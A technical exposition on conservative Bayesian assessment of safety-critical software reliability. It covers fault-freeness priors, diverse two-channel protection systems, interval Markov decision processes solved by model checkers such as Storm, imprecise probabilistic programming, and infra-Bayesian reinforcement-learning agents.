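The simplest prior is uniform, treating all probabilities of failure on demand from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With it, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the probability is below 0.001. But an assessor who holds this prior is 99.9% sure, before any testing, that the system fails more than once in 1,000 demands, which is an odd belief about formally verified software. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can supply a better complete prior from their own judgement. People who estimate probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, soon find out whether they were right, but an expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns the true failure rate of a reliable one.

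### Updating every prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference does without a complete prior. It has four steps:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0005.
2. These statements pick out a credal set, which contains every prior that agrees with them.
3. Bayes' rule turns each of these priors into a posterior, using the same test results.
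4. The assessor reports the least favourable result, such as the highest probability of failure on the next demand.

In the cases below, the worst prior puts all its weight on a few points, so the calculation only has to locate those points, not update infinitely many priors one by one. Such a prior would be absurd as an opinion, because it treats most values as impossible. But Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the assessor believes only the partial statements, and that the worst prior is a cautious reading of them.

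The method gives only the upper probability of failure. The lower probability is usually close to 0, because the system is nearly perfect under some prior in the set. An assessor who accepts the system only if the worst result is good enough applies a form of the worst-case rule, which evaluates each option by its lowest expected value.

### A bound from one statement of confidence

Suppose the assessor has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure on demand is at most y, and will say nothing more. The probability of failure on the next demand is the average of the possible values, weighted by belief. To find the highest average that fits, we move every piece of belief to the largest value it can take. The 1 − x moves up to y, and the remaining x moves up to 1, which stands for a system that fails every time. This gives

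P(failure on the next demand) ≤ y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) derived this result in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. They wanted to test reasoning that came up in the early 1990s, during the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, met the original target of 0.0001. At one stage the argument seemed to be that they were reasonably confident of 0.0001, so they could safely treat 0.001 as the true figure.

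Setting y = 0.0001 and the bound to 0.001 gives

x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x = 0.001

so x is 0.0009/0.9999, or about 0.0009. The assessor needs about 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim before 0.001 is a safe figure. With 95% confidence, the bound is 0.0501, which is 50 times too high. Strengthening the claim hardly helps, because even with y = 0 the doubt x could not exceed 0.001. As far as the assessor has said, all of the doubt might concern a system that never works.

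### What successful demands add

One success rules out a system that always fails, so testing lowers this bound quickly. Bishop and colleagues calculated the bound for an assessor who starts with 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0005. The upper probability of failure on the next demand is 0.0105 before any testing, 0.0030 after one success and 0.00057 after 50. The worst prior still has two points, one at 0.0005 and one higher, but the higher point moves down as successes accumulate, because a system with a high failure rate would probably have failed already.

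However, the bound never falls below 0.0005, even after a million successes. The assessor has stated no beliefs about values below 0.0005, so the worst prior puts all of that confidence at 0.0005 itself. The assessor could add a confidence for some much smaller value, but people judge such extreme probabilities badly. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to say that a simple, formally verified system may have no faults at all.

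### The probability of fault-freeness

The probability of fault-freeness is the probability that the software contains no fault that could make it fail. Software with no faults succeeds on every demand, so successes reduce the weight on every failure probability except 0. This table gives the upper probability of failure on the next demand for three assessors. All three are 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0005, but they differ in how much of that confidence is in fault-freeness.

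| Demands without failure | No stated belief in fault-freeness | Fault-free with probability 0.5 | Fault-free with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 | 0.00040 |
| 100 | 0.00054 | 0.00028 | 0.00008 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 |

Before testing, the belief makes almost no difference to the bound. After 1,000 successes, the bound is about 16 times lower for the assessor who started with 0.9 than for the one who said nothing about faults.

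A proof can directly raise the probability of fault-freeness, but it gives no obvious reason to choose one small failure rate over another. That probability also depends on what counts as a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that would violate safety requirements where the software is used, and they note that a subcontractor might instead count departures from a written specification. Under that second definition, a proof could raise the probability close to 1 even if the specification were wrong.

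Under the safety definition, the viewer has no design fault that matters if the proof tool, the specification and the model are all right. The hospital's doubts about these three sum to 0.151, so the probability of fault-freeness has a starting lower bound of 0.849. Hardware can still break, but engineers usually assess that separately.

### Surviving as many demands again

Strigini and Povyakalo ask how likely a system is to get through a given number of future demands after a run without failures. The assessor states only P, the probability of fault-freeness. The worst prior puts P at 0 and the remaining 1 − P at a single failure rate q. If the system has survived t demands and has to survive t more, the posterior probability that it does so is

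R = (P + (1 − P)s²) / (P + (1 − P)s), where s = (1 − q)^t

Here s is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first t demands. If q is very high, s is close to 0 and the clean record shows that the system is almost certainly fault-free. If q is very low, s is close to 1 and even a faulty system will probably survive. The worst case lies between these. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives s = √P / (1 + √P), and the lowest value of R is

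R = 2√P / (1 + √P)

Suppose a system has prior probability P of being free of faults, and it then completes n demands without failure. The lowest possible probability that it also survives the next n demands is about 0.974 for P = 0.9 and 0.828 for P = 0.5. With P = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the failure rate that gives this minimum is about 0.0007. A faulty system with that rate has a probability of about 0.49 of surviving the first 1,000 demands, and the same probability of surviving the next 1,000.

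The result no longer depends on t, only on the ratio of future to past demands. The same formula, with a different exponent for the future demands, gives the lowest survival probabilities for other ratios.

| Future demands compared with past ones | P = 0.5 | P = 0.849 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 0.974 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| As many | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.974 |
| Ten times as many | 0.596 | 0.888 | 0.927 |
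| Unlimited | 0.500 | 0.849 | 0.900 |

For example, if a carmaker's safety system has a 0.5 probability of being fault-free and the whole fleet gets through a year without a failure, the probability that a fleet of the same size gets through another year is at least 0.828. If the system is instead tested without failure for ten times its planned life, the lower bound on the probability that it gets through that life rises to 0.974. Over an unlimited future, the bound falls to P, here 0.5, because a system with any fault eventually fails.

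This is most useful when the required failure rate is too low to test. Aviation rules require that a catastrophic failure not be expected during the entire life of an aircraft type, which people often translate as one in a billion per flight hour. No one can run enough tests to show this, but a 0.9 probability of fault-freeness would meet the requirement on its own. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that this would satisfy regulators, since the system would still have a 0.1 probability of containing faults, and might then fail on 1% of flights. A fairly small number of tests could rule that out, and the airlines' successful flights would then add evidence.

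### A backup that may be perfect

The probability that a system is fault-free also helps when one system backs up another. Sizewell B has a software-based protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one, and either can shut down the reactor. As with two proof checkers, multiplying their failure rates would be wrong, because a demand that is difficult for one system is often difficult for the other.

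Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, obtain a valid product by describing the simple system, or channel, differently. They call it "possibly perfect", which means that there is some probability that it will never fail, however long it runs. Write pA for the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB for the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Then

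P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

Whether channel B is perfect is fixed once it is built. So if we know pA, the probability that channel A fails on a demand, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail this time. We can therefore multiply pA by the probability that B is imperfect. The product is an upper bound on the probability that both channels fail, because an imperfect B may still work when A fails. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 0.01 probability of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. A formal proof, together with good reasons to trust the specification and a test record without failures, is natural evidence that B is perfect.

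The difficulty returns when the assessor is unsure of pA and pB, because opinions about them may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers were careful, with pA = 0.0001 and pB = 0.01, or careless, with pA = 0.0019 and pB = 0.19. The averages are 0.001 and 0.1, and their product is 0.0001, but the average of the two products is 0.00018, nearly twice as high. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under assumptions they find plausible, three estimates are enough for a safe bound that allows for such a link. Littlewood and Povyakalo treat the same problem in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*.

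### The cost of a partial prior

Conservative inference can require far more testing than inference from a complete prior. Salako and Muhammad compare the two for the claim that a system will survive its next 46 demands with probability of about 0.99. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. For the conservative analysis, they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate: from 0 to one in a million, from one in a million to a cut-off, and above the cut-off. With cut-offs of 0.0001, 0.00002 and 0.00001, the same claim requires about 47,000, 39,000 and 40,000 failure-free demands respectively.

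These partial priors put more than 99.98% of their belief above the cut-off, but they give different results because they distribute it differently within that range. The uniform prior spreads it evenly, so nearly all of it lies at failure rates that a few hundred successes make very unlikely. The worst prior concentrates it at a rate of about 0.0002, and a system with that rate would survive 4,602 demands about a third of the time. The extra 35,000 or more demands are needed to allow for belief concentrated at such a low rate, which the uniform prior happened to exclude.

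This comparison has little bearing on verified software, because the partial statements come from a uniform prior under which failures are likely. By Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, an assessor who can justify a 0.9 probability that the software is fault-free needs about 160 successes to make the same claim about the next 46 demands. That is about a thirtieth of the number needed with the uniform prior, even though the assessor still considers the worst case. The starting belief matters more here than the choice between a complete prior and a partial one.

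### Why one failure can hold the lower bound at 0

Suppose the hospital gives the viewer a 0.9 probability of being fault-free and says nothing about the other 0.1. The viewer fails on one scan and then opens a million scans correctly. The lower probability that it opens the next scan is 0, even though common sense suggests that it is very reliable.

The failure proves that the viewer has a fault, so the prior weight on a failure rate of 0 disappears and only the other 0.1 is left. The hospital hasn't said which failure rates that 0.1 covers. One prior that fits puts all of it at a rate of 0.99, so after the failure the whole posterior is at 0.99. A million successes would be almost impossible at that rate, but Bayes' rule only compares the rates that a prior allows, and the failure has ruled out this prior's only other rate, 0. By moving 0.99 closer to 1, we can make the probability of another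 success as small as we like. Other priors in the set put the 0.1 at a rate of one in a million, so the upper probability of success stays close to 1. The interval runs from 0 to nearly 1, however long the run of successes.

Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because a worst case can only reflect the beliefs that the assessor stated. Their logic is sound, but hardly anyone believes that a system must be either perfect or nearly useless, so a lower bound of 0 is a sign that the hospital left something it knows out of its stated beliefs.

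It needs to add some belief that the viewer is very reliable but not perfect. It could, for instance, put a probability of 0.90 on failure rates up to one in a million, 0.09 on rates between one in a million and one in 10,000, and 0.01 on everything above that. After a failure, the middle range can still explain a long run of successes, and its probability increases with each success. The lower probability of surviving the next 1,000 demands then rises towards 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905. The middle range has to start above 0, because otherwise a prior could put that range's weight on rates so small that the failure would exclude them too.

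The claim about the next 46 demands also depends on the upper end of the middle range. If the range extends above about 0.0002, no amount of later success is enough to support the claim. With lower cut-offs it can still be supported, but one failure raises the total number of demands required from 39,000–47,000 to 52,000–63,000. With the uniform prior, the total is 9,229.

Regulators may not accept a system that fails during acceptance testing. In Britain's nuclear industry such a failure would be unacceptable whatever the statistics implied, as Littlewood and Wright (2007) report in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, if the developers repair the fault, it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the successes in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count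 from zero.

### A worst case for one claim only

A prior that is the worst for one claim can be very favourable for another. Suppose a prior puts probability 0.9 on a failure rate of 0 and 0.1 on a rate of 1. Before testing, it is as pessimistic as a 0.9 probability of fault-freeness allows, but after a single success it implies that the system is certainly fault-free. The worst prior also changes with the number of future demands, so an assessor has to find it again for every new claim.

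Strigini and Povyakalo warn against taking one worst-case posterior and reading other quantities from it. Bishop and colleagues had done this two years earlier. They calculated a "conservative" probability of fault-freeness from the prior that is worst for the next demand, and this probability rises towards 1 as successes accumulate. For an assessor who starts with a probability of 0.5 for fault-freeness and 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 0.0005, they give about 0.57 after 500 successes. But another prior that fits the same statements puts 0.49 of the probability at failure rates so close to 0 that 500 demands would almost never reveal a fault. The posterior probability of fault-freeness is then only 0.501, and it cannot exceed 0.505 however many successes follow.

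A million successful scans can't show whether a viewer is perfect or fails once in a trillion scans. Failure-free operation can therefore reduce the upper probability of failure over the next year, but it can hardly raise the lower probability of fault-freeness, which depends on the proof and on the evidence for its specification and model.

### Demands that are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that demands are independent, so that each success is new evidence. This assumption fails if successes come in long runs for some reason other than reliability. Suppose the viewer mishandles only scans from a particular make of scanner, and the hospital doesn't buy one until next year. Ten thousand successes this year are then little better evidence of reliability than a hundred.

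Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that tests are independent. Besides the failure rate, their model has a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If this probability is 1, the system either succeeds on every demand or fails on every demand. A system with a failure rate a little above 0.0001 then has about a 0.9999 probability of passing any number of tests, so further tests give no more information.

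The analysis used three complete priors for the failure rate, each with an average of 0.0001, and gave a probability of 0.05 to positive dependence and 0.05 to negative dependence. As successes accumulated, the worst-case confidence that the rate was at most 0.0001 rose, peaked and then fell towards 0. Under independence, confidence rose towards certainty. The doubt about negative dependence had no visible effect, so the whole fall comes from the 0.05 for positive dependence.

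The worst-case confidence fell because none of the three priors gave any probability to fault-freeness. Each implied that a system with independent demands would eventually fail, so an extremely long run without failures pointed to positive dependence. The worst prior also assumed that every system with positively dependent demands had a failure rate above 0.0001. Salako and Zhao report that preliminary results with some probability of fault-freeness agree much better with the calculation under independence. This probability limits the fall. If the assessor gives 0.9 to fault-freeness and at most 0.05 to a faulty system with positively dependent demands, the worst-case confidence after an endless run of successes is at least 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947.

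### Justifying the starting belief

An assessor needs good evidence for the probability of fault-freeness because it has so much influence. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two arguments: the same organisation may have built similar products that proved to be fault-free, or its verification methods may be known to catch a certain share of faults. Both depend on knowledge of past products, which is uncertain because a product that has never failed may still contain a fault. They therefore replace "fault-free" with a failure rate very close to 0, which a long record can support. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues apply this idea to a backup system in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where they call the simple channel "quasi-perfect".

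A proof doesn't determine the probability either. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, so an assessor who assigns 0.9 to every program with a proof is probably too generous. The 0.849 for the hospital is based on invented ranges.

The starting belief and the test record may also share a mistake. Littlewood and Wright model an argument that combines a proof against a specification with successful tests judged by a test oracle. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt about a claim to a third of what it was with tests alone. But in other cases, adding a completely successful second part to the argument reduced confidence in the claim.

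If the hospital's specification doesn't mention left and right, testers could pass mirrored scans and count them as successes. If the specification has a 0.05 probability of being wrong, and a wrong specification would cause failures that no tester notices, the lower probability of surviving as many demands again drops from 0.959 to 0.921. Even after decades of testing, the lower probability of getting through the following week can't rise above 0.849/0.899, or 0.944. To raise that limit, the hospital would have to ask surgeons to look at the scans without reference to the specification.

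Whether a particular verification standard justifies a particular number is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to test. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, points out that safety-critical software should be so good that neither late checks nor years of use reveal any faults, so counting faults and failures can't show which standards work. He proposes experiments on the theory itself, to check whether confidence in fault-freeness leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation.

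## Can a proof hold for a whole set of models?

So far the hospital's proof has covered a single model and none of the doubt about that model. Engineers can extend the proof to cover some of that doubt. If they are unsure of a number in the model, they can prove the property for every value the number might have, and the proof then holds as long as the true value lies in that range.

### Transition probabilities within bounds

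Engineers often describe a system that involves chance as a Markov chain, which has a set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to every other state in one step. These probabilities depend only on the current state. A simple chain for the viewer has two states, working and failed, and a small probability of moving from working to failed at each scan.

A Markov decision process adds actions, which are choices somebody makes in each state, such as whether to restart the viewer tonight. Each action has its own transition probabilities, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Probabilistic model checking, a form of formal verification for these models, calculates the probability that a property holds, or the best probability that any policy can achieve.

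All of this assumes exact probabilities, which engineers seldom have. In an interval Markov chain or an interval Markov decision process, each transition has a lower and an upper bound instead, as defined in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026). At least one probability distribution must satisfy the bounds, so *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) requires the lower bounds out of a state to add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. Each state and action then has its own credal set, the set of all distributions over next states that respect the bounds. Because the conditions are linear, each of these sets has flat sides and a finite number of corners, like the triangle for the viewer's next session.

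Suppose the viewer fails on each scan with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003. The probability that it gets through 100 scans without failing is between 0.997^100 (about 0.740) and 0.999^100 (about 0.905). The probability that it fails at least once is therefore between about 0.095 and 0.260.

This calculation holds even if the scans are not independent, as long as the chance of failure on the next scan stays within the bounds whatever happened on earlier ones. If the engineers knew only that each scan, considered on its own, fails with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003, the Fréchet bounds on the probability of at least one failure in 100 scans would be 0.001 and 0.3.

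### The worst case, one step at a time

For models with many states and actions, a model checker works backwards from the end. Let V_n(s) be the highest probability of success that the operator can guarantee from state s with n steps left. With no steps left, it is 1 in states that count as success and 0 in the others. For each earlier step,

V_(n+1)(s) = max over actions a of [ min over p in K(s,a) of Σ p(s′) × V_n(s′) ]

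where K(s,a) is the credal set for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The minimum finds the least favourable distribution, and the maximum picks the action that does best against it. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the most favourable case. If there is no deadline, the checker repeats the step until the values settle.

The minimum is easy to find. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of the field, describe a method that starts by giving every next state its lower bound. It then hands out the remaining probability, beginning with the worst state and filling each one up to its upper bound. Suppose a working viewer can stay working, need a restart or fail, with these invented values and bounds:

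| Next state | Value V_n | Bounds | Least favourable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0 | 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Restarting | 0.80 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.040 |
| Working | 0.90 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.957 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.961, which leaves 0.039 to assign. Of this, 0.002 goes to failure, 0.030 to restarting, and the remaining 0.007 to working. The new value is 0.040 × 0.80 + 0.957 × 0.90, or about 0.893. The most favourable distribution would give 0.898.

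The model checkers PRISM and Storm implement these methods, according to Suilen and colleagues. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) lists both among the mature general-purpose tools. The interval features are newer than the rest. Storm's developers are still working on them, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026).

One tutorial uses a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with a probability of about 0.631. If each face can instead have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, the best strategy guarantees only a 0.4315 probability of winning, while the most favourable die within those bounds would let the players reach 0.7961. Changing each face's probability by at most a sixth of its value therefore produces a range 0.36 wide. In this game, a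 small error in the die affects the chance of winning much more than the players' choices do.

Model checkers can add a small error of their own, because they stop calculating when the answer is close enough. At Storm's default precision, three algorithms gave the same fair-die answer to six decimal places. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision setting from one in a million to 0.1, Storm returned 0.582.

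### A fixed rate or one that changes

The recursion allows a different worst case for each state, action and step. It is as if an opponent, called "nature" in the literature, picked a new distribution within the bounds each time. Researchers call a model rectangular if nature's choice in one place never restricts its choice in another. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) expresses this by writing the set of models as a product of separate sets, one for each state and action.

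Interval models are rectangular by definition, so each minimum involves only one state and one action, which makes the models quick to solve. Suppose the viewer has the same unknown failure rate on two wards. An interval model ignores this link and lets the rate be 0.003 on one ward and 0.001 on the other. The lower bound on safety is still valid, because the larger set includes all the realistic cases, but it may be lower than necessary. If the engineers keep such links, even finding the worst case for a given policy is NP-hard in general. Credal networks can similarly become very hard to calculate when a shared cause links their parts. Storm can also handle parametric models, in which several transitions share one unknown number, but the formula for the answer grows quickly. Volk and colleagues found it already very large for a version of the game with only 90 states.

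There is a similar choice about time. Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, separates three readings of the same bounds:

- **A fixed rate.** One set of transition probabilities applies at every step, but nobody knows which.
- **A rate that changes with time.** The probabilities can be different at each step, but they don't depend on how the system reached its current state.
- **A rate that depends on the past.** The probabilities can also depend on everything that has happened, for example if the viewer fails more often after a busy day.

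Each reading allows every process that the one above it allows, and more, so moving down the list can widen the bounds on an answer but never narrow them.

The reading makes no difference to the worst-case probability that the viewer fails within 100 scans, because the worst case is a rate of 0.003 on every scan. More generally, Suilen and colleagues report that a fixed and a changing worst case give the same result in rectangular models when the goal is to maximise a total reward. A similar result holds for the probability of eventually reaching a state in an interval Markov chain. When there is no deadline, the least favourable choice in a state is the same on every visit, so allowing it to change does not make the worst case any worse.

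Other questions do depend on the reading, such as how likely the viewer is to work for 100 scans and then fail during the next 100.

| Question | Fixed but unknown rate | Rate that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Fails within 100 scans | 0.095 to 0.260 | 0.095 to 0.260 |
| Works for 100 scans, then fails within the next 100 | 0.086 to 0.192 | 0.070 to 0.235 |

The highest figure, 0.235, is possible only if the rate changes from 0.001 for the first 100 scans to 0.003 for the next 100. It is reasonable to assume a fixed rate for software that never changes and runs on the same computer with the same mix of scans, but not for a viewer that receives updates and scans from new equipment.

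### Where the intervals come from

Engineers can set the bounds by judgement or estimate them from data. Suppose the hospital counts 18 failures in 10,000 scans. A standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate then runs from about 0.0011 to 0.0028, which fits inside the bounds of 0.001 and 0.003.

Most models have more than one uncertain transition. If there are 50, and each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, the chance that at least one misses could be close to 1. That chance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so 99.9% confidence in each interval is enough for 95% confidence in all 50 together. The interval for the 18 failures then widens to about 0.0007 to 0.0037, and the probability of a failure within 100 scans becomes roughly 0.07 to 0.31.

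The final claim is therefore that, with 95% confidence, the probability of failure within 100 scans is at most 0.31. If any interval doesn't contain its true rate, the proof is still correct, but it covers a set of models that doesn't include the real system.

The usual way of calculating confidence intervals also assumes that the rate stays the same while the data comes in, but the recursion allows it to change at every step. If the rate does change, the 18 failures are mainly evidence about the average rate over those 10,000 scans, and next month's rate could be outside the interval.

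Transitions that never occur in the data cause a different problem, because their lower bound is 0. If a viewer stuck in a restart recovers each minute with a probability of at least 0.0001, it is certain to recover eventually. If that lower bound is 0, the lower bound on the probability that it ever recovers is also 0, however high the upper bound. Many methods avoid this by requiring each transition either to have a lower bound above 0 or to be left out of the model. No finite record can show that a transition is impossible, so engineers who leave one out are relying on their own judgement.

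### Programs that produce credal sets

Writing out a model state by state is slow, and many people would rather write a program. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a small language for this, embedded in Haskell. Their funders include the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research agency.

A program in this language can toss two kinds of coin. An ordinary coin has a known probability of heads. A "Knightian" coin can have any probability of heads from 0 to 1. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. To represent an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the program tosses a Knightian coin to choose between two ordinary coins, one with a 0.6 probability of heads and one with 0.9.

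The compiler turns the program into a compact diagram that records which combinations of tosses lead to each result. Ordinary coins have fixed weights in the diagram, while the weights of Knightian coins are left unspecified. Each way of setting every Knightian coin to always heads or always tails gives one ordinary distribution over the results, and the credal set contains all the weighted averages of these distributions. These extreme settings are enough because the probability of any result changes linearly with each coin's bias when the other coins are held fixed.

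In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Two Knightian coins have four settings, which put the probability of reaching the goal in two moves between 0.36 and 0.81.

Each Knightian coin has a name, which shows whether two unknowns are the same. Suppose a fair coin picks one of two branches. In one branch a Knightian coin chooses between red and green, and in the other a Knightian coin chooses between red and blue. Green scores 10, blue scores −10 and red scores 0. If both branches use the same named coin, green and blue are always equally likely and the expected score is exactly 0. If the coins have different names, the expected score can be anything from −5 to 5. The language doesn't let a program use the same name twice along one path, because it would be unclear whether the second use referred to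 the same toss or a new toss with the same bias. A program for 100 scans therefore gives each scan its own unknown, which allows the rate to change between scans.

An unknown can also have no effect on the result. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that doesn't hide the car. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host has two doors to choose from, and nobody knows how he chooses. The program represents his choice with a Knightian coin, and the probability of winning by switching is still exactly 2/3.

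Each extra Knightian coin doubles the time needed to try every setting, so 100 separate unknowns would need about 10^30 calculations. The recursion for interval Markov models handles the same 100 scans in 100 small steps, because only the current state matters. For general programs, Liell-Cock and Staton give two faster methods. The first carries intervals through the diagram in a single pass. Its bounds always contain the true ones but can be too wide, and for the program with the shared coin it gives −5 to 5 instead of 0. The second adjusts the unknowns step by step towards a worse result, but it can stop before it reaches the worst case.

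A result in their paper shows why such answers need checking. The robot now has to cross a road, with a score of 10 for reaching the far side and −10 for stopping in the middle. On each move it goes forwards with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and if it doesn't, it goes back with a probability of at most 0.2. The paper gives 4.5 as the worst expected score after two moves. However, if the forward probability is 0.5 on both moves and the robot never goes back, it reaches the far side with probability 0.25 and stops in the middle with probability 0.5. By the paper's definitions, its expected score is then −2.5, which is lower than the stated worst case.

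### Learning agents that keep a set of models

A system that learns while it works can also keep a set of models. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, is a theory of agents that may not have the true description of their surroundings among their hypotheses. Like the interval methods, it judges each policy by its worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working reinforcement-learning agent of this kind. (Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards.)

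The theory replaces probability distributions with affine measures, or a-measures. An a-measure is a distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b added to it. If f is the reward for each possible history, the a-measure gives it the value

a(f) = λ × E_μ[f] + b

where E_μ[f] is the expected reward under μ. An ordinary credal set is the special case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0. The agent's value for a policy is the lowest a(f) in its set.

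The offset records the value of the possibilities that an observation has ruled out. Suppose the next scan comes from a new scanner with probability 0.9 in model A and 0.2 in model B, and scans from old scanners always display correctly, which is worth 1. The agent then learns that the scan comes from a new scanner. Ordinary updating would discard the old-scanner cases, but this procedure gives model A a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1, and model B a scale of 0.2 and an offset of 0.8. If a scan from the new scanner displays correctly with probability v, its value is 0.9v + 0.1 in model A and 0.2v + 0.8 in model B. These equal the plan's values before the observation, so the agent has no reason to abandon a plan that it had good reason to make. A final rescaling makes a guaranteed reward of 0 worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 worth 1. With only one a-measure, the procedure reduces to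 Bayes' rule, and in a check on four simple problems the new agent behaved identically to a Bayesian one.

The experiments use bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms", each with an unknown chance of a reward. In one test, the chance of reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and it can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents it was compared with had priors concentrated at single corners of the allowed range, so some of them picked arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have picked arm 2. They also tested Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent found the best policy, but it already knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so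 there was no set of models to guard against.

The most informative test has two arms with reward chances of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the better arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on which kind of world it is in, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 that it is risky. The greedy Bayesian agent always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. The Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

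| Risky worlds | Agent | Disaster rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, starting at 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, starting at 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, starting at 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, starting at 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950 |
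| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, starting at 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, starting at 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent whose starting belief is badly wrong, but no better than a greedy one whose starting belief is right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution gives it a median regret about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian.

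The wrong belief also has to be extreme. The regret figures imply that the trap goes off about once in 100 pulls, for an average loss of 10 per pull in a risky world. The better arm earns only 0.4 more per pull, so a greedy Bayesian who knows which arm is better will avoid that arm if the probability of a risky world is above 0.04. The experiment tested only probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, so it doesn't show how the agents compare when the starting belief is moderately wrong.

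The trap test also doesn't examine the situation that motivates the theory, because the true kind of world was always one that every agent had considered, though the Bayesian agents gave it too little weight. The program handles only small problems without changing states, so it can't yet solve even the interval models that Storm solves.

### Wrong numbers and missing states

Proving a property for a set of models protects against wrong numbers in a model whose structure is right. If the viewer's true failure rate is 0.0027 rather than 0.002, the guarantee for 0.001 to 0.003 still holds. The proof does not protect against anything the structure leaves out. A model with only the states "working" and "failed" cannot represent mirrored scans, even if every transition has the vacuous interval from 0 to 1.

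The hospital put the probability that its model is wrong at up to 0.10. Part of that is for inaccurate rates, which the engineers can handle by using intervals. The rest is for missing states and transitions, which the proof still doesn't cover. The 0.05 for the specification doesn't change either, because every model in the set has to satisfy the same specification.

Engineers can partly allow for missing states by adding one called "anything else" and counting it as a failure. If the viewer can enter this state with a probability of up to 0.0005 per scan, the upper probability of failure within 100 scans rises from 0.260 to 0.296. But engineers can't estimate the 0.0005 from data, because they can't count events they don't know how to recognise.

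## Does Dempster–Shafer theory give reliable confidence in a safety argument?

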